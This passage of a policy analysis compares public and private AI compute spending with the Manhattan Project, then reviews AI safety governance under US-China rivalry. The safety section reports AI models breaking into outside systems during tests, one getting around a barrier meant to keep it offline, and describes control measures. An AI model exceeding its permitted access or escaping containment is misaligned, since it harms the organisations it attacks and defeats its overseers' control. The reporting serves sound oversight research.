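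| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 announcement | Over $5 billion | Commitments by agencies, covering more than one year |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | The Energy Department's AI and quantum office |
| Senate draft for 2027 | $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices |
| Awards of July and October 2026 | About $410 million | Research projects, at least one lasting three years |

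None of these figures measures money paid out. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. The Department of Energy is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The awards are also provisional, since the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) names 278 winners but states that selection does not commit the department to pay them. The department later announced twelve larger awards, worth $159 million, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which counts 297 projects in the first year.

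Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". Interviewed for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis. If it was, the net bet would be smaller than the announced one, and the mission would be repeating what Cohen described at Clinch River, where a large project took money from the research around it.

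Companies have promised about half as much as the agencies. The companies' commitments rose from over $800 million in July to $2.5 billion in November, and include cloud computing, access to AI models, scientific expertise and some direct funding, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Google offered $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. According to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026), Microsoft offered $60 million, including $20 million in engineering and other support. A credit usually costs a company less to provide than its list price, so $2.5 billion probably overstates what the companies are giving up.

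The United States is betting that it can double its scientific productivity within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year. The White House describes the goal as doubling research and development "output", which a government could in principle achieve by doubling the budget. The Department of Energy refers to "productivity and impact", which is harder to achieve. Neither has an agreed unit of measurement, so Gil's successors may end up arguing about what doubled, whereas ASCI's managers could count operations per second.

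### The machines that are running

The first major computer added for the Genesis Mission is Lux, at Oak Ridge. OLCF, the laboratory's supercomputing centre, says it has just over 4,000 AMD chips. Lux entered the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers, in 14th place in November 2026. AMD helped pay for it. Half of its computing time goes to Genesis and half to AMD and other partners, who pay for access.

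Bigger machines are on order. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes Solstice, a planned system with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. AMD puts the combined public and private investment in two Oak Ridge machines, Lux and Discovery, at $1 billion.

Elon Musk's company xAI already had 200,000 chips in its Colossus computer in March 2025. That is about 50 times as many as Lux has, though Lux's chips are newer and faster. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, more than all the federal commitments to Genesis. In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge.

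### Who owns the computing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) traces the shift toward company ownership in a dataset of about 500 systems. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The United States had about 75 percent of the performance and China 15 percent. These national shares are based on where the machines are located, but many of their users are in other countries.

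Governments' share of AI computing fell even though they bought far more of it than before. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of public systems grew 1.8-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 34 in six years, while that of private systems grew 2.7-fold a year.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is still broadly representative. Public laboratories tend to publicise their machines more than companies do, so the true private share could well be higher than 80 percent. Any secret military systems would lower that share.

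Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a newer dataset that counts chips instead of supercomputers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The 71 percent is not directly comparable with the 80 percent, because it leaves out other private owners such as xAI, but the increase shows that ownership was still becoming more concentrated in a few companies.

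The companies that develop the best-known AI models often don't own the computers they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own nearly all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A government that wanted to take over a frontier model and the computers running it would therefore have to deal with at least two companies.

### Land, power and permits

The American government supports private computing in ways that hardly appear in its budget. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It later added Portsmouth in Ohio. Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth once enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous amounts of electricity, and much of the transmission equipment is still there.

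| Site | Planned project | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10-gigawatt data centre, 10 gigawatts of new generation | $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for gas power, $4.2 billion from a SoftBank company for the grid | Construction due to start in 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | AI campus with 2 gigawatts of gas power | Over $100 billion, private | Partnership announced |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1-gigawatt data centre, about 2 gigawatts of generation | Not announced | Lease under negotiation |

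The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) gives the Ohio figures. Through a trade agreement, the US government has obtained Japanese money for a private company's electricity supply at Portsmouth. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, stresses that the company it chose for Savannah River has won only the right to negotiate.

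NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* explains why developers want to build on federal land. Permits come faster, local opponents have fewer chances to object, and land already polluted by nuclear work faces fewer environmental hurdles. Because a company's chips lose value every year, a quick permit can be worth more than a modest grant. Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed banning AI data centres from all federal land because of pollution and energy costs.

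Whether this makes the government a party to the bet depends on who loses if it fails. If demand for AI collapsed, shareholders and lenders would take the first losses, and at Portsmouth perhaps Japan would too. The government would be left with empty buildings on land that already needed cleaning up. It might also choose to rescue the workers, utilities and banks that had relied on its encouragement, and no budget includes that possible cost.

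Governments also influence how much companies can buy and sell. American export controls limit which foreign customers can get the best chips, and military and civilian agencies buy AI services. In 2022 Congress approved $39 billion in grants for chip factories, far more than the Genesis commitments. In August 2025 the government converted part of that support for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. These factories make chips for many purposes, so only part of the money is a bet on AI.

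### China's funds and domestic chips

Most other governments set out their plans in 2024 and 2025, and some of the amounts will have changed since. China's plans are the largest and the hardest to add up. The third phase of its national semiconductor fund, created in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. Like the American grants, it supports the whole chip industry. In January 2025 this fund helped set up a 60 billion yuan AI investment fund, so adding the two would count some money twice.

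Since 2022, China has been building a national computing network called "East Data, West Computing". Its eight hubs are meant to move computing work from crowded eastern cities to provinces with cheaper land and electricity. By mid-2024, officials reported 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment, or more than 200 billion yuan including the spending it had attracted.

Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese governments would supply up to 400 billion yuan of that year's capital spending on AI, about 0.3 percent of the country's output. If that is right, China was already spending close to the share of national output that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The figure is the upper limit of a forecast, and no published budget exists to check it against. Local governments and state companies do much of the spending, and what they call an AI project may include ordinary buildings and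 power lines.

Chinese policy also aims for independence from American chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that regulators had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. This guarantees customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, but a yuan may buy less computing in the short run because domestic chips have been less efficient. Some of the capacity already built has reportedly gone unused. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle.

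### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories in February 2025. It planned four or five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest. In July 2025 the Commission proposed that the European Union cover up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment. Host countries would be expected to match that contribution, and private investors would supply the rest.

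Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER, came from an earlier programme. Germany and the EU jointly paid for the machine, which opened at Jülich in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. A gigafactory would have about four times as many chips and, unlike a research centre, would need commercial customers.

In August 2024 Britain's newly elected government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its predecessor had left no money for them. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh machine. The Treasury's reversal had little to do with new evidence about the technology. The government's wider plan, published in July 2025, came to about £2 billion and aimed to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, was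 already working by then.

Canada's C$2 billion compute strategy, announced in 2024, sets aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and C$700 million to encourage private data centres. Another C$300 million goes to a fund that helps smaller companies pay for computing time. Canada has also pledged 500 megawatts of AI computing capacity, one twentieth of the capacity planned for Portsmouth. The megawatt figure measures electricity and does not show how much taxpayers will spend or who will own the machines.

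### The Gulf states and Asia

In the Gulf, public and private money are hard to separate. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42, whose chairman is the UAE president's brother, is building it, and OpenAI and several other American companies joined the first 1-gigawatt section. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. Gulf rulers can commit money quickly and without much scrutiny, but they cannot make the advanced chips these projects need, and both companies need Washington's permission to buy them. In November 2025 the American Commerce Department allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

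In late 2024, Japan planned to support AI and chips with more than ¥10 trillion by 2030, including grants, loans and guarantees. Some Japanese money also goes abroad. GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* mentions a $1 billion partnership with the Energy Department in June 2026, in addition to the gas plants at Portsmouth.

South Korea's government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, three times the previous year's amount. It also arranged to get about 50,000 of the 260,000 chips that Nvidia promised to Korean buyers in October 2025. The rest were for private groups such as Samsung and Hyundai.

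India approved a five-year AI programme in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion. The programme subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent chips from private data centres, rather than building one large machine. If a better chip appears or demand falls, the government can stop renting the old ones, which it could not do if it owned a supercomputer.

### Against the Manhattan Project's share

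*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent, would be about $122 billion today. The next table shows what share of one year's GDP each programme would take if the government spent the whole amount in that year. This deliberately exaggerates the annual effort for programmes lasting several years.

| Programme | Amount | Share of one year's GDP |
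|---|---|---|
| United States, Genesis commitments | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| China, government AI investment in 2025 (bank estimate) | 400 billion yuan | 0.3% |
| European Union, gigafactory fund | €20 billion | 0.1% |
| Britain, compute plan | £2 billion | 0.07% |
| Canada, compute strategy | C$2 billion | 0.06% |
| South Korea, proposed AI budget for 2026 | 10.1 trillion won | 0.4% |
| India, AI programme | 103.7 billion rupees | 0.03% |

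South Korea matches the wartime share, but its budget also covers training and the use of AI in factories and public services. The Genesis commitments would have to be about 24 times larger, and fall within one year, to reach the same level. Genesis is not a heavy bet by the definition used for the earlier cases. The American government spends nearly $200 billion a year on research and development, so the mission is within its ordinary range of spending.

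In the United States, the heavy bet on AI computing is private. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share and three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Much of this money buys equipment for services that customers already pay for, so the spending is less speculative than K-25 was in 1943. But the companies are building for much more demand than they have today.

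### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The commission proposed giving AI, cloud and data centre companies long-term contracts and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for their supplies. The Manhattan Project received a similar rating in September 1942.

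Berg and Ho worked out how much computing such a project could buy. They assumed that it would pool private resources and spend about $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 percent of GDP, the share that the whole of NASA, and not only Apollo, received at its peak. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take 80 percent of each year's money for hardware, and assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. The three years together then buy as much as $779 billion would at the starting price.
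2. At 22 billion operations per second for each dollar, this gives about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second at full speed.
3. Chips in a training run achieve about 40 percent of their full speed, but using less precise numbers doubles it, which leaves about 1.4 × 10²².
4. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the machine performs about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

At 0.4 percent of GDP, the estimate would be half as large. A second method, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gives 27 million H100-type chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run at the time and 10,000 times that of GPT-4. They estimated that the project would make this much computing available about two years sooner, with roughly one of those years coming from pooling existing computers.

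The machine would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. That was a startling amount for one site in mid-2025, but the private plan for Portsmouth is already larger. The money is no longer startling either, since 1.4 percent of GDP is well above what Berg and Ho assumed. A national project could still pool computers, but the five largest owners have customers for theirs. The government would have to compensate those companies, and hospitals, banks and software firms would lose services they now use.

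Berg and Ho also name obstacles that money can't easily remove. Engineers usually test a method at several intermediate sizes before a very large training run, and each test takes time. A government that launched the project during a war over Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from, might be unable to get them. Crash programmes have a familiar problem in that the emergency that justifies one may also cut off its supplies.

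Supporters of a single project can make a better case for it on security and control than on money. It could keep its most dangerous models behind military-grade protection, and might end the race between American companies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually means less danger. That benefit disappears if the project starts or speeds up a race with China.

Opponents question whether China is in such a race. The commission's report offered little evidence that Beijing had a crash programme for general AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival would try to stop the United States from building a visible, energy-intensive project to dominate it, and might sabotage the data centres. The secrecy that protected Los Alamos would be hard to repeat at a site using more electricity than a large city.

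The opponents have the stronger case on present evidence. Companies are already spending more than the proposed project would, so the government would mainly be buying control. It could seek some of that control through security rules and contracts, which are cheaper and easier to reverse.

### The present programmes on the historical scale

We score four programmes here by the same rules we used for the thirteen historical decisions. "China" means the central government's combined effort, and "UAE" means the Abu Dhabi campus.

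| Programme | Rival | Access | One manager | Shielded budget | Several routes | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear |
| China | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| EU gigafactories | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| UAE | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |

Genesis gets "Partly" for one manager because Gil directs the mission but more than 15 agencies keep their own budgets. It gets "Yes" for several routes because the Energy Department buys from competing chip makers, and ASCI got a "Yes" for the same reason. This rating is generous, since AMD's and Nvidia's chips do the same kind of work and both would suffer if scaling stopped working. China gets "Partly" for access because a computer scientist lectured the leadership at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025. The public record does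 not show whether he argued for more spending on computing. G42 runs the Emirati project but has no priority access to American chips.

No programme has a clear "Yes" for a single manager with priority, the feature most closely associated with technical success among the nine historical bets. Genesis matches ASCI's row, except that Genesis has a rival in view and ASCI did not. ASCI is probably the better guide to how Genesis will turn out, but the pattern among the historical bets was statistically weak, and the comparison is now weaker still for three reasons.

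The first is private ownership. Groves could tell DuPont to build a reactor, while Gil has to persuade companies to donate computing time and Congress to pay for the rest. The people most like Groves in the American effort, if there are any, run competing companies. The scores for Genesis are therefore a poor guide to whether American AI as a whole will succeed.

Commercial use also began early. The atomic bomb and the V-2 earned nothing during development, but AI companies sell each model while they build the next, so customers provide both money and evidence of usefulness. That evidence is limited to today's products. Sales of AI help with software, for example, don't show whether AI can double a nation's scientific productivity.

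Finally, AI computing has many buyers. The American government was the only customer for the Saturn V, and the programme shrank when the government lost interest. If a state abandoned its AI programme today, most of the data centres would keep running. The programme would also have fewer local defenders than Clinch River had, at least after construction. The Paducah project is expected to employ 8,000 people during construction and 600 afterwards, or one permanent worker for roughly every $170 million invested.

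## What has happened to AI safety under competition

Companies provide most of the money being bet on AI, so they also make most of the decisions about its safety. Governments began trying to influence those decisions in 2023. That November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test these models.

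### The American order of 2023 and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something harmful (Federal Register, 2023). Until officials set better criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

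The order required companies to report their test results, but it gave no official the power to stop a training run or a release. Later accounts, including one by PPC Land (2026), overstate it by saying that it required safety tests before a model's release.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also told officials to identify any agency actions taken under Biden's order that obstructed that policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

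The dates suggest that party politics drove the repeal, though the wording suggests that rivalry did. The Republican platform promised the repeal in July 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model only in the week after Trump carried it out.

Some binding rules remained outside the federal government. A California law of September 2025 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model in Europe. But in 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

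### New names for the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its funding was not cut with the change of name. The institute had grown out of a task force with £100 million to spend, and in 2025 its website listed its funding as £66 million a year.

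The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), it was to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety. It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. NIST (2025) describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI's jobs of helping the industry and examining its products can conflict, as the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs did before Congress split it up.

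CAISI has had little money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. For 2026, Congress again provided $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's work on AI, according to a letter to Congress published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The British institute received roughly eight times as much, although Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. The comparison is loose because other American agencies also test AI models and do not publish what they spend on it.

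The White House now wants to spend more on CAISI. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million and add 34 posts for AI work at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

Only part of that increase would go to preventing harm. About $11 million is for evaluating the abilities, weaknesses and security threats of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million is for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The stated purposes of the whole increase include spreading American AI abroad and dominating foreign competitors. The full $27 million would be about 0.5% of the Genesis commitments.

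The same budget would cut NIST as a whole by 54 percent, though two thirds of that comes from not repeating one-off projects that Congress had added. It would also cut $707 million from CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. MeriTalk reports that CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The White House has since made CISA partly responsible for overseeing frontier models.

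### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. In May, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had inherited similar 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

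The White House also drafted an order inviting companies to let the government examine their most capable models for 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours before. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

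Several people had been lobbying Trump about the draft. According to press reports collected by SiliconANGLE (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks opposed it, while OpenAI supported it. Sacks, who had recently stopped being Trump's AI adviser, had at first indicated that he would not object. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing system and slow down releases. He also worried that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

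On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) compares it with the draft. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* attributes the shorter review to industry's complaint that 90 days would delay products.

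| | Order of October 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access | Voluntary access |
| Models covered | Those trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The most capable models | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Government's time with the model | None | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Power to block a release | None | None reported | Expressly ruled out |

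The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered. The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", who may get it before the public does, although many accounts count them back from public release. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a company could offer a single day and still comply.

The 2026 order covers less than the 2023 one. The earlier reporting rule covered biological weapons, manipulation and models that might copy themselves, while the new threshold concerns only hacking. But the new order gives officials access to the model itself instead of only a company's account of it, so they can find things the company missed or preferred not to report.

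Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying covered models, and leaves NIST with only a consultative role. The Treasury has an unusually prominent role. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, suggests that it is one of the few departments that still have enough cybersecurity staff.

Ferren expects the leading American companies to take part, if only to head off stricter rules. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in the same article, warns that companies already testing carefully will volunteer and gain the government's endorsement, while careless ones can decline without penalty.

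### The unpublished testing framework

Officials presented the resulting framework to the main AI companies at the White House on 4 August 2026. The administration decided not to publish it, so the best account comes from the sources in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

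Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt from government review. Such an exemption would cover the Chinese models that most worry US officials, though Chinese developers were unlikely to submit them anyway. Some smaller American companies that release open models fear that customers will prefer products the government has reviewed.

Under one reported provision, which would go beyond earlier rules, a company would hold a model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access while the government reviews it. Companies often use new models internally for months before selling them, and an unreleased OpenAI model had taken part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Limiting internal use would therefore give the government some influence over the period when nobody outside the company can see what a model is doing.

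On 9 September, 28 organisations, including left-wing consumer groups and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, on ARI's website (2026), they accepted that some details may have to stay secret but argued that the public and Congress need to know the standards and procedures. They closed by arguing that public discussion would help the country keep its lead over China, so by then even critics of the administration were presenting openness as a way to win the race.

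Rivalry has also limited what allied governments can test. PPC Land, citing CNBC's sources, reports that Anthropic told the European Commission it needed Washington's permission to share Mythos. The American government generally opposed giving the model to other governments because it wanted to stay ahead. The Commission reached an agreement on access only on 1 June, after weeks of talks.

### The White House accord

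That summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In July, Britain's institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own cybersecurity evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so the count doesn't show how often they would do this in ordinary use.

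On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of five AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) and of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the accord's four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
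2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The White House AI safety accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Existing controls had not prevented the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's model got around a barrier meant to keep it off the internet.

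Gan predicts that the accord will not slow development, because each company can still use as much computing as it likes to make models more capable and gains as much as before from finishing first. Better auditing may even lead companies to speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same pace. Because they speed up in response, the chance falls only to 66 percent.

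The prediction about incentives is persuasive, but the model does not account for how well auditors or board committees do their work. It also assumes that each company chooses one level of research effort and keeps to it, so it leaves out the possibility that a board committee delays a particular AI system after a bad audit. The accord allows such a delay but does not require it.

### China's rules and contacts with Washington

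China has had binding rules since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, a power that the American order of June 2026 disclaims. But many of the rules concern political content, and Article 2 exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. The dangers that worried the White House in 2026 can arise before a company offers a model to anyone.

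China also softened these rules in the hope of commercial gains. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text asks providers to take effective steps to make it more accurate. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight. China later added a rule on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025.

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is narrow, but each side would benefit from keeping it whatever the other did. Trump took technology executives to a summit with Xi in May 2026, a week before he postponed the order on frontier models.

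Both governments have since been recruiting partners. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A few weeks earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement in favour of growth. All 193 members of the United Nations were invited to discuss AI in Geneva that July. Governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first in written submissions before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first.

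### What the laboratories promised

OpenAI made the most specific promise about resources. In July 2023 it pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It broke up the team doing this research in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

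Testing time seems to have shrunk too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, since software can run thousands of tests overnight, but people still need time to think of new ones.

The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the decision, and would still keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Companies rarely admit so directly in official documents that a rival's behaviour can lower their standards.

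Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful research. Anthropic might then lose its position without making the world safer. Gan's figures give this argument some support, since one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

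A quarter is still a substantial reduction in risk, and a promise to stop only when others do may never take effect. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *The Next Web*, its signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

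Anthropic kept other restrictions, and in the same February the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Courts have since ruled both for and against the company. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. DuPont could insist on its own safety margins at Hanford because General Groves needed the company and listened to it. A contractor that can lose its contracts for refusing has much less power to protect people than DuPont had.

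### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses count as attention to safety because their purpose was to prevent harm.

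In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes what it changed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also make a written, evidence-based case that a model is safe. The company reviews each model before moving it from research to internal use, and again before release.

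The pauses show that a leading company can stop for days despite intense competition, but they were short and came only after something had gone wrong. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the models began breaking into other systems. If so, the case resembles Apollo 1 and Windscale, where people inside the programme had noticed at least part of the danger beforehand. That same day, with its frontier training still suspended, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to act more independently, and its president signed the White House accord.

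Basu also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A listed company might find it harder to justify a long pause to its shareholders. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with the limit rising in steps. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each step. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring AI ability by perplexity, the prediction-error metric Pachocki had used in his essay that month.

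Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work together. He doubted that the measure would work as a limit, because companies could game it and a cap on prediction error would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which barely affects the measure.

His objection applies to a cap on any single measure, including Gan's limit on computing for research, because a company under pressure will look for gains that the measure doesn't count. The two companies could combine several measures and revise them as training methods change. Publishing the figures is useful even without a cap, because Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide their progress.

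The proposal also has a legal problem. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, and Gan notes that lawyers have raised this concern even about the meetings on safety standards the accord calls for. American guidance judges joint work on standards by its effects, so an agreement on safety tests is easier to defend than one on prices or output. A limit on capability falls between the two. OpenAI had already argued in a policy proposal that such choices belong to democratic governments, which have intelligence and secure facilities that no company can match.

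### How much of this did rivalry cause?

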